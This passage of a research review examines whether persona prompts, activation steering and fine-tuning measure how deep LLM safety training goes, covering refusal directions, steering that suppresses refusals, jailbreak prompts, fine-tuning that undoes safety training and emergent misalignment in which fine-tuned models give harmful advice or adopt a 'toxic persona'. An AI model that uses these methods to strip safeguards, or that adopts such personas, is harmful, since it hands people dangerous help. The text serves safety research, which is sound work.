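Role-play that produces harmful answers should count as reaching a bad persona. If a user asks Corvin, the invented swindler, how to empty a grandmother's pension, and he explains it correctly, the user can steal her money whether or not the model was acting. Safety training is supposed to prevent that answer, so an in-character instruction that produces it exposes a weakness in the training. But the answer doesn't show that a malicious character survived training and speaks sincerely when it appears. Sturgeon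 and colleagues' results are evidence against that for ordinary role-play, at least where facts are concerned.

Some answers raise value drift without being harmful in this sense. A model playing Voldemort should say something dreadful when asked what he would do as ruler of the world, and a novelist who requested the scene would want it to. Personascope combines such speeches with practical help for harmful requests in one score. Reporting them separately would show whether a model with high value drift is dangerous or just plays villains well. Testers should also run each persona with and without the instruction to stay in character, since that instruction accounts for most of the difference between 0.18 and 0.64 for GPT-4.1's Voldemort.

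## What do experiments on a model's internal activations add?

When Corvin comes back after a few sample answers, a tester can't tell from his reply whether the model has taken on his character or just stopped refusing. Researchers with access to the model's activations have ways to tell these apart. Activations are the long list of numbers that each layer of the network produces for every token the model reads. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across that list. Researchers can measure how strongly the pattern is present, or steer the model by adding more of it.

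### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that refusal in 13 open chat models depends largely on one direction in each model's activations, and that suppressing this direction removes refusals. The safeguard is therefore concentrated, because no single change would have removed all these refusals if the models had learned to refuse each kind of harmful request separately.

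A model that has stopped refusing hasn't necessarily adopted a different persona. It may answer a question about poisons in the tone of an encyclopedia, but still call itself an AI and condemn dictators when asked about them. The persona selection model leaves open the possibility that safety training adds a refusal that applies whichever character is speaking, and the refusal direction is consistent with this.

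Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, later found several directions that control refusal independently of one another. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of requests that involved hate speech or help with crimes, were too vague to answer, or treated the model as a person. Each kind had its own direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

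Yet steering towards any of these directions made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly changed how they worded the refusals. With the direction for safety refusals suppressed, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. The different kinds of refusal seem to have a shared component as well as more specialised ones.

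A concentrated safeguard may still be hard to get past with a prompt, because a researcher can act on the refusal direction directly, while a user can only write text that may or may not weaken it. Joad and colleagues cite earlier work by Kissane and others in which base models already refused to a substantial degree, so testers need a base model for comparison here too.

### Does the model recognise the harm?

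A model's activations might reveal whether a prompt has produced a villain who knows he is doing harm or a helper who has misunderstood the request.

Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared a model's activations at the end of the user's request with those at the last token before the reply. When a model went on to answer a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but its activations just before the reply resembled those for harmless requests that it answered. The researchers then followed harmless requests with a question about whether the request could cause harm. Steering along a harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes. Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, even though it made the model refuse when responding to the request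 itself. Some jailbreak prompts lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* and *HARC*, both from 2026, support this separation. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* finds that a multilingual model recognizes harm in its middle layers and writes the refusal in its late layers, along almost unrelated directions. *HARC* finds separable directions in five model families, though their separation varies by layer. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that even a very large boost to harm recognition caused no additional refusals. This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that their harmfulness direction made models refuse harmless requests, so researchers may not yet be isolating the same thing.

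A strong harm signal is weak evidence that a model playing Corvin understands the harm it is doing, because the signal may reflect little more than the wording of the request. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 15 models and confirmed that the two signals appear at different positions. But the harm signal at the end of the request became unreliable when they reworded the requests. In every model, a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words ranked requests by harmfulness better than the detector Zhao and colleagues had built. The signal just before the reply did better. It caught 44% of harmful requests, while the models' own refusals caught 32% with the same number of false alarms. However, it largely followed each model's decision to refuse, and much of the gain came from replies that hedged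 or refused in unusual words.

### The model's picture of the user

Refusal also depends on how the model represents the user, which persona tests rarely consider. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 13B chat 100 harmful requests, reworded to make the harm less obvious. The model answered, or showed willingness to answer, 39% of them. When the researchers steered it away from representing the user as selfish, the rate rose to 52%. Steering it directly against refusal raised the rate only to about 42%.

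Telling the model about the user's character had a different effect. Most claims of bad character made the model answer less often, and among the claims of good character, only curiosity made it answer noticeably more often. The researchers suspect that the model discounts users' claims about their own good character.

The steering also changed how the model interpreted requests. When the researchers translated its activations into text, the text described a supposedly unselfish user who had asked for misinformation about a current event as planning a "fictional study" to make readers think. A prompt full of Corvin's answers might work partly this way, since it provides evidence about Corvin and also about the sort of person who would consult him and what that person wants.

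The comparison with refusal is limited because the directions for a selfish user and for refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.88, so the two interventions overlapped a great deal. Some of the similarity may come from the method, since the researchers built both directions from yes-or-no questions with "yes" as the matching answer. Their refusal direction also had a much weaker effect than the one Arditi and colleagues derived from harmful and harmless requests. The experiment shows that the model's representation of the user can affect refusal, but it doesn't establish that this representation generally matters more than the refusal mechanism.

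Ghandeharioun and colleagues also found that harmful content remained readable in earlier layers even when the final reply was safe. Reading replies from those layers produced an answer to about 56% of the requests, compared with the usual 39%. But the 56% counts a request as answered if any of many layers produced an answer, and the best single layer reached only about 40%. Different layers seem to block answers to different requests. The result shows that training left harmful knowledge in place, but not that it left a bad persona in place, since a model can have the knowledge without the persona.

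### The Assistant Axis

The Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues is closer to a measure of persona. They wrote five system prompts for each of the 275 characters and asked 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per character. A language model judged whether each reply was in character. For every character that the tested model had played often enough, the researchers averaged the activations over its replies, and they did the same for the model's default replies. Then they took the difference:

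Assistant Axis = average for the default Assistant − average for the characters the model had fully played

A reply's position on the axis is the projection of its activations onto this direction. A higher value means the model is closer to its default self and further from the average of the characters.

The axis has a counterpart in base models. The researchers steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the axis taken from their post-trained versions and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the models described therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. Unlike in the earlier comparison, the base models wrote this text themselves. Post-training appears to have started from a helpful human professional and added other associations, such as being an AI.

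Lu and colleagues tested whether position on the axis predicts harm, using two-turn conversations. The model first answered an unrelated question while playing one of the 275 characters, then received one of 440 harmful questions. The further its first reply was from the Assistant on the axis, the more often its second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position on the axis therefore accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers.

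The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant on the axis, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures how far a model has moved from the Assistant, but not which character it has moved towards. In this respect it is more like Personascope's measure of identity adoption than its measure of value drift. The axis is better at ruling out harm than at predicting it, since first replies near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

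A model may still be partly the Assistant when it plays another character. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) broke the activations of Gemma 3 4B into narrower features and compared the default Assistant, four role-played characters and the characters in stories that the model wrote. The role-played characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) kept a core of features associated with the Assistant and added their own. The story characters lacked this core. If villains work the same way, a prompted Corvin is the Assistant with added features, and the earlier formulas simplify when they treat the two as separate characters in a mixture. But none of the four role-played characters was a villain, and the model is small.

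### Holding a model near the Assistant

Lu and colleagues also tested whether they could make a model safer by keeping it near the Assistant. Their method, activation capping, sets a floor for the model's position on the axis. If the position is below the floor, the method raises it to the floor, and otherwise it changes nothing:

new activation = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where h is the original activation, v is the Assistant Axis, h·v is the position on it and τ is the floor. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their role-playing data, which was close to the default Assistant's average. They applied the floor at several layers at once, at every token.

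In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping reduced harmful answers to persona prompts by nearly 60%. The models did no worse on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is strong evidence that position on the axis influences harmful behaviour rather than just correlating with it.

The Assistant's character also seems to protect against harm in a way that refusal doesn't. When the researchers steered models towards the Assistant, the models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, Llama, playing an eco-extremist, suggested vandalism and cyber attacks against polluting businesses before steering, and boycotts afterwards.

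Even after a 60% cut, the persona prompts would produce harmful answers roughly a quarter to a third of the time, far more often than the same questions did without them. The researchers also used the same tests to choose the best of many settings and to measure the result, so the result may be slightly inflated.

In one conversation, the user told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading. With capping, Qwen still accepted the role but suggested legal alternatives or refused. Without capping, it gave unethical advice at first, but after several ordinary how-to questions its activations returned to the Assistant's range. When the user then asked about a fake passport, it refused half the time. A test that puts a harmful question straight after the persona prompt would miss this recovery.

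It isn't clear how widely capping would work. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds that floors set in English do not transfer to other languages. Lu and colleagues did not test reasoning models or the leading commercial models, whose activations outsiders can't read. Outsiders may have to use text to steer those commercial models instead. In Ding and colleagues' long coding sessions, adding a single anchor to the context largely restored the Assistant's usual manner.

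### When prompts and steering disagree

If prompts and steering measured the same weakness, a persona that is safe with one should be safe with the other. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, tested this with 25 personas built from the "Big Five" personality traits that psychologists use, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. They gave four models about 380 harmful requests from eight areas, and a safety classifier judged the answers. These are the average shares of harmful answers:

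| Model | Persona in a system prompt | Persona through steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 25.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 28.9% | 3.5% |

Llama would seem the safest of the four models if tested only with prompts, but by far the most dangerous if tested only with steering.

The most surprising result came from a highly conscientious and agreeable persona, one that is cooperative and follows rules. On Llama 3.1 8B, it gave harmful answers 3.8% of the time with a system prompt and 81.8% with steering. The researchers had matched the two methods so that the persona was equally strong in harmless conversations. For a persona low in conscientiousness, the rate was lower with steering (29.5%) than with a system prompt (41.4%).

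The harmful answers from the cooperative persona were coherent and on topic, and the ranking of personas remained reversed even when the researchers weakened the steering until it caused less harm overall than prompting did. These results suggest that the reversal didn't happen just because steering is a cruder intervention that damages the model.

Li and colleagues found a more specific explanation in Llama's activations. The direction for conscientiousness points partly away from the refusal direction, so steering towards it also weakens refusal. Describing the same trait in a system prompt doesn't have this side effect. Two kinds of persona prompt produced very similar activations (cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.92), but activations under steering and prompting were much less similar (0.11 to 0.20). The explanation works less well for combinations of traits and for other models. The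 same cooperative persona was also the most harmful under steering in one of two reasoning models, but not the other.

Steering can also make a trait look hard to reach. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) steered a model towards ten traits and had another model score the results from 0 to 100. At the strongest setting, carelessness rose from 2.8 to 96.2, but self-interest rose only from 7.7 to 20.8. Both scored low by default, so a test without steering would have shown little difference between them. The researchers attribute the resistance to safety training. This is plausible, but solitariness, a harmless trait, also reached only 62.4, the second-lowest score of the ten. Without the same measurements on a base model, we can't tell how much of the resistance comes from training and how much from a steering direction that captures the trait poorly.

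### Do prompts and activations measure one property?

In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, examples and steering add to the same log-odds, which suggests that prompting and steering are two ways of changing one quantity. Li and colleagues' results show that this does not extend to harmful behaviour in general. Bigelow and colleagues asked only yes-or-no questions about a persona's views, which gave the model little reason to refuse. Li and colleagues counted answers to harmful requests, where weakening refusal can be enough to produce a harmful answer whatever the persona.

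So prompts and activations measure different properties. They can agree on how readily a model expresses a persona's opinions, but whether the model helps with something harmful also depends on its refusals and how it represents the user. How dangerous a persona is when prompted seems to depend mostly on what its description means, since Li and colleagues found similar rankings in all four models, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.96. How dangerous it is under steering depends on how directions are arranged in a particular network.

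Activations are therefore more useful for explaining a crossing point than for replacing it. A tester could add Corvin's sample answers one at a time and record the model's position on the Assistant Axis and the strength of its refusal signal after each. If the model moves far from the Assistant before its refusals weaken, the persona probably caused the weakening. If refusals weaken while the model stays close to the Assistant, the prompt has more likely got past a safeguard without bringing out Corvin. Steering results alone would be a poor guide to which personas users can reach. They rank the cooperative rule-follower as Llama's most dangerous persona, but it almost never gave harmful answers when a prompt asked for that persona.

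## Do prompts and fine-tuning agree on how shallow the training is?

A tester could train the model on Corvin's answers instead of putting them into a prompt, and count how many it takes to bring the persona back. Fine-tuning reversal, the loss of safety training after further training, often takes very little data, and the data need not be harmful. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B chat to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful answers on a safety benchmark rose from 1.5% to 23%. Training it to write database queries raised the rate to 15%, and training it on school mathematics to 3%.

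Another way to measure the depth of safety training is by how much further training it takes to bring a persona back. If safety training had removed Corvin, teaching him to the model again should take about as much data as teaching it any unfamiliar character. If it takes much less, he was probably still there. Under the persona selection model, training examples and prompt text are the same kind of evidence, so a persona that returns after a few sample answers in the prompt should also return after fine-tuning on a few.

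Insecure code and bird names already count against this prediction, since both changed the persona when used for fine-tuning but not when placed in a prompt. The same kind of example can apparently be strong evidence during training and almost none in context.

The amount of training is also an unreliable unit, because how much one example changes the network depends on settings that the tester chooses. The choice of data matters at least as much. Google's Gemma 1.1 7B gave harmful answers less than 3% of the time after training on the three harmless tasks that Qi and colleagues used, but 82% of the time after training on harmful examples, close to Llama's 89%. A tester who used only the conversation-summary task would have found Gemma's safety training far more durable than Llama's, even though the two models differed little after training on harmful examples.

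### Why reversal takes so little

Qi and colleagues looked for an explanation by comparing trained models with their base models one token at a time. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from another model, and had the trained model and the base model predict every token of each answer. At each position they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are:

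divergence = sum over all tokens v of P_trained(v) × log [ P_trained(v) / P_base(v) ]

The divergence between a trained model and its base model is zero if they make identical predictions. For Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, it was large over the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much smaller after that, so the trained models predicted the rest of the answer much as their base models did.

Changing only the opening of a reply can make a base model look safe. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2%. The same opening reduced the rate for Gemma's base version from 85% to 1%. A base model has learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining a request seldom go on to fulfil it.

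The same concentration could explain why fine-tuning reverses safety training quickly. Fine-tuning changes a model most where its predictions are furthest from the training text. A safety-trained model gives the opening words of a harmful answer a very low probability, so those words produce the largest corrections. In the experiment with harmful examples, Llama's predictions changed most for the first tokens, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 88% within six training steps.

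To test this explanation, the researchers repeated the training with a penalty that kept predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's. Llama's rate then rose only to 5%, and Gemma's to 2%, so protecting the openings is enough to protect most refusals. Safety training may still have changed other things, because a model that opens with a refusal will rarely go on to produce text that would show those changes.

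Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, found a similar pattern in the vocabulary of refusals. They identified 50 tokens, such as "cannot" and "but", that a trained Qwen model is more likely to produce than its base model. As they fine-tuned the trained model on data that included harmful examples, its confidence in these tokens and its safety fell together. But when they blocked all 50 tokens in Qwen 2.5 7B, harmful answers rose only from 33.5% to 41.5%, so most of the safe answers evidently didn't depend on those words.

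Qi and colleagues attribute training's concentration on openings to the training data. People who write example replies don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has little chance to penalise what would come after one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a reason that would apply even with complete refusals as training data. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, the base model can already continue it, so there is little left to learn from the later words. They prove that if the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its prediction there (roughly, how far a small change to the network can move it) is below

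C × √(2ε)

where C is a constant for the network. With a probability of 0.99, the limit is about 0.14 × C, so later tokens contribute little to training. With a probability of 0.5, it is C itself, which rules out nothing. Lyu and colleagues measured probabilities in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and found that they rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off. They argue that values around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text, which is fair, but at such values the theorem no longer does the explaining. The measurements support the general idea better than the proof does.

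If safety training mostly changes how a model begins its replies, prompts and fine-tuning can exploit the same weakness. Corvin's sample answers show the model how Corvin begins a reply, and training on harmful answers changes how the model begins one. A model with better-protected openings might then do better on both measures. But we would learn little about Corvin from this agreement, because any text that changed the opening would have much the same effect.

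### More safety data, faster reversal

Speed of reversal has an odder problem as a measure of depth, because Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models with more safety training can lose it faster. They trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then trained each version on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The versions trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety fell more steeply and they ended up less safe than the versions trained on fewer. Their higher starting point can't explain why they finished lower, though it might explain the steeper fall.

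Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, the softer spring stretches more. In their theory, the amount of data behind a behaviour plays the part of stiffness. If a model learned from a large body of pre-training text and a much smaller safety dataset, a little new data disturbs its fit to both, but in very different proportions:

rate of loss on safety data ≈ (size of pre-training data / size of safety data) × rate of loss on pre-training data

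The ratio is very large for real models, which would explain why a little fine-tuning can remove refusals and leave the model's general abilities intact. This explanation fits the finding that the initial fall was faster in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama versions with more pre-training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the theory and argues that the examples most likely to cause reversal are those to which the trained model assigns the lowest probability, much as Qi and colleagues found for opening words.

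The formula treats all the data as one mixture that the model compresses together, whereas real safety training comes last. It also seems to predict the opposite of what the experiment found, since more safety data makes that spring stiffer, which by itself should slow the loss rather than speed it up. The researchers attribute the faster loss to a model springing back harder the further training has moved it from its pre-trained behaviour. This conjecture is reasonable, but it rests mainly on two small models. If it holds more widely, heavily trained models will look shallow when judged by speed of reversal.

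Another option is to measure how harmful a model can become, regardless of how quickly. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tampered with 21 open-weight models using nine methods that change a model's weights or activations. For each combination of model and method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Without this limit, some models scored as very harmful after losing much of the ability that would make their help useful.

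Every model, including five with special defences against tampering, could reach a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst case is therefore almost useless for ranking current open models. An average over different kinds of tampering separates them better, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of safety training. Hossain and colleagues found signs that base models and their post-trained versions differ in how well they resist tampering, but in opposite directions in the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

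These scores also depend on how hard the testers try. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to at most several hundred. Worst-case scores for prompts also depend on the testers' effort.

### One persona behind both?

All these studies count harmful answers rather than changes of character. Research on emergent misalignment is more directly about personas. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with wrong answers in a single area, such as health, law or car maintenance. The model became broadly misaligned whichever area they used. After training on bad car advice, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

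To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They trained it on GPT-4o's pre-training data so that it would pick up features the model had before post-training. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that became more active after the bad training and steered the model with each one. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

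OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) notes that in the chat version of GPT-4o, the same feature is most active on prompts that tell the model to take on an abnormal persona. This is the most direct evidence that prompts and fine-tuning can bring out the same bad character. It doesn't show that they do this equally easily, or that a persona prompt would fail without the feature.

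Later work suggests that the pattern isn't limited to GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning weakens other features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that restoring these can realign a misaligned model, although suppressing many of them has only a limited ability to cause misalignment. Fine-tuning may therefore strengthen the villain persona and weaken the Assistant persona in partly separate ways.

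If fine-tuning measured the depth of safety training, a model without any should turn bad more easily. Wang and colleagues could check this because OpenAI has a version of GPT-4o that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. This suggests that safety training gave no protection, though 6,000 examples may be so many that any difference had disappeared, as it does for Corvin after ten sample answers. When the researchers used reinforcement learning on the reasoning model o3-mini, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. So whether safety training appears to make a difference can depend even on which kind of further training is used.

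Training on smaller amounts of bad data would be more informative. Wang and colleagues came close to this by keeping the total at 6,000 examples and varying the share that was bad. Broad misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became more active at 5% bad data, while the model still passed every behavioural test. Measuring this feature might therefore reveal differences between models that we would miss by counting bad answers.

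Good behaviour came back at least as easily as it had disappeared. After the training on insecure code, about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same number of examples of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with programming. But a few other kinds of misbehaviour stayed above their original levels, and after retraining, the model given health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code.

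This result weakens the case for using reversal as a measure of depth. If safety training is shallow because a little data undoes it, then the bad training was shallow too, since 120 examples largely undid 6,000. Perhaps any recent fine-tuning is easy to undo, especially when the new data push the model back towards a character that much longer training had already established. A tester could check this by teaching a model a harmless habit, such as answering in the style of a sea captain, and measuring how quickly unrelated training removes it. If the habit disappears as fast as the refusals do, rapid reversal is little evidence that safety training is shallower than other fine-tuning.

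### Fine-tuning can blur every persona

Fine-tuning may also disturb the model's ability to play characters at all. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) compared the original versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models with versions fine-tuned on insecure code and control versions fine-tuned on secure code. Each version answered a 30-item questionnaire about moral values ten times as each of 100 personas. A model with a firm grasp of a persona should give nearly the same answer to a question all ten times.

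The researchers measured stability as one divided by the typical spread of these repeated answers. Stability fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code, which means the spread roughly quadrupled. But it also fell by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, and the spread grew to about two and a half times its original size. Most of the instability therefore came from the fine-tuning itself rather than its harmful content.

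Harmful data did have an effect of its own. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 73% of the time, compared with 48% after secure code and 19% before fine-tuning. When its answers to a repeated question changed, most moved by a single point on the scale after secure code, but many moved by two or more after insecure code.

Stability fell less, by 26%, in two Qwen models trained on correct medical advice. Those runs used gentler settings as well as different data, so the comparison can't separate their effects. None of the models showed a clear loss on a general knowledge test, and all three versions of GPT-4o answered a simple lookup task perfectly, so a general breakdown doesn't explain the drops in stability.

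The secure-code result means that a fall in Corvin's crossing point after harmless further training would be hard to interpret. The training may have weakened whatever kept the model from adopting him, or it may have made every persona less stable, including the Assistant. Comparing Corvin with a matched harmless persona would help to tell these apart. A standard safety test would not have revealed the change in stability, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o kept their high alignment scores after training on secure code.

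### Do the measures rank models alike?

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They studied unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge, in this case knowledge of biology that could be misused. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct, saved eight versions from each, and added one public model, for a total of 65 models. They tried to bring the knowledge back with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering, and scored the models on multiple-choice questions where guessing gets about 25%.

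At first sight, the measures agree fairly well. Three factors explained 89% of the variation in how well the different methods worked across the 65 models. Models that were vulnerable to light tampering, such as fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text, tended to be vulnerable to prompts too. Adding tampering results to prompt results improved predictions of how well the most effective prompt would work on a model, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors, but it didn't improve predictions of the average prompt's success.

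Fine-tuning aimed at recovering the knowledge behaved differently, and it is the kind most like training a model on Corvin's answers. It stood apart from the other methods in the analysis of underlying factors. These are the scores for the best version from each unlearning method:

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After the best prompt | After the best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
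| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| PullBack and proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |

Ranking the models by how well they resist prompts gives almost no indication of how they rank against tampering. Gradient difference did best against prompts but second worst against tampering, while random misdirection did rather badly against prompts but second best against tampering. The rankings don't agree any better when gradient difference and tamper attack resistance, which left their models barely fluent, are excluded. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate of how the rankings are related, but they show that a model's rank in one can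 be a poor predictor of its rank in the other.

Fine-tuning is more reliable as an upper limit on what prompts can recover. In 64 of the 65 models, the more successful of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt. It also matched or beat a separate prompt-based method from the UK AI Security Institute in 60 of the 65. So if fine-tuning can't bring something back, prompts probably can't either. But when fine-tuning succeeds, as it did with nearly every method here, that is little evidence of what prompts can do.

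Che and colleagues also tested refusals, which are closer to the subject of personas, in nine versions of Llama 3 8B. Fine-tuning again did better than the best prompt in all but one, a version whose makers had trained it to comply with everything. But vulnerability to the standard prompts did not clearly correlate with vulnerability to tampering, though with only nine models, the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Tampering results did correlate with the success of a commercial method that prompts the model over several turns of conversation, which suggests that whether prompts and fine-tuning agree depends on the kind of prompt.

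Their prompts differ from the ones that matter most for reachability. Three of the five methods search automatically for strings of tokens that raise the model's score, and do not use ordinary context. The researchers also tried prompts with many examples but left them out of the comparison because they consistently failed in this setting. Losing knowledge of biology also differs from losing a character, since Corvin needs few facts that the Assistant lacks and differs from it in his willingness to use them.

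A model's safety training can look much deeper after extra training when tested with harmful openings, but hardly different when tested with fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B chat extra training to recover from harmful openings. When they then supplied the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully 3% to 5% of the time, compared with 42% to 57% before. Its safety training also held up slightly better when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data still undid it.

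No study appears to have compared persona reachability with fine-tuning reversal on the same models. The versions Ji and colleagues trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers would be a good place to start, because the amount of safety training is known. A tester could find the crossing points of Corvin and a matched harmless character in each version, then fine-tune copies on increasing numbers of each character's answers. If more safety data lowers Corvin's prior odds, reaching him by prompting should take more sample answers. If Ji and colleagues are right that more safety data also makes reversal faster, restoring him by fine-tuning might take fewer training examples. The two measures would then rank the same models in opposite orders.

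## Does deeper training make bad personas harder to reach?

If the amount of context needed to reach a persona measures how thorough training was, stronger training should increase that amount. Berczi and colleagues came closest to checking this, but in reverse. They trained a bad persona into GPT-4.1, then used context to bring the ordinary assistant back.

Researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 biographical facts about Hitler for five epochs (passes through the data). At different stages, they tested it with and without a context full of questions and answers in which the model speaks as an ordinary AI, for example by saying that it doesn't wear glasses because it has no body. Without this context, the model identified itself as Hitler 71% of the time after two epochs and 99% of the time after five. Adding the context recovered 68% of the alignment the model had lost after two epochs, but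 only 14% after five.

The more training a persona had, the harder it was to dislodge with context, much as Arora and colleagues had found in small networks trained on synthetic data. The drop from 68% to 14% is also roughly what adding the evidence to the prior log-odds predicts. Suppose that alignment recovers in step with identity, so that 71% falls by about two thirds to 23%. That is a shift of 2.1 in natural log-odds. The same shift would lower 99% only to 92%, a recovery of about 7%. Higher starting odds could therefore explain the drop even if the later model was just as responsive to context.

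This is the best support so far for using context to measure training, but it may not carry over to safety training. Berczi and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers about one man's life, then contradicted them in context with more questions and answers of the same kind, so the training and the context were bound to act on the same thing. Safety training consists largely of refusals and helpful replies, whereas the facts that bring out a notorious person are about birthplaces and favourite music. Safety training also has to make many characters less likely, and making Corvin less likely may not make Voldemort less likely.

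Two of their other results show how much the format of the context matters. In the models from the first two epochs, the first four to eight assistant answers in the context made the Hitler persona more common, probably because the question-and-answer format resembled the fine-tuning data. They also trained a version that adopted the persona only when a question carried a special tag. Assistant answers with the tag reduced the persona's rate from 60% to zero, but the same kind of answers without the tag raised it to 72%. If safety training is similarly tied to a format, a persona might be hard to reach through ordinary chat but easy to reach through other kinds of text.

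### Characters that hold under pressure

Several groups have developed training that is meant to go deeper than usual. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a saboteur who hides malice in helpful advice. They described each persona in about ten first-person statements. A larger model answered questions as that persona, and preference training taught the small model to favour those answers over its own. The small model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on these.

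To test whether this training went deeper than role-play, they added instructions to drop any act and answer naturally, then had a classifier try to identify the persona from each reply. Personas set only by a system prompt often gave way to the usual helpful assistant. Steered personas held up better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and trained personas held up best on average.

A second test resembles the Hitler experiment more closely. The original model wrote the first reply in its ordinary manner, and the trained model then had to continue when the user asked to hear more. The context thus contained one reply's worth of evidence for the old Assistant. These are the classifier's F1 scores, where 1 means that it identified every persona correctly:

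| Model | Preference training only | With the self-written data added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The models in the second column had more training as well as a different kind, so the comparison doesn't show that self-reflection is what helped. This matters little for reachability, since the models with more training resisted the context better either way.

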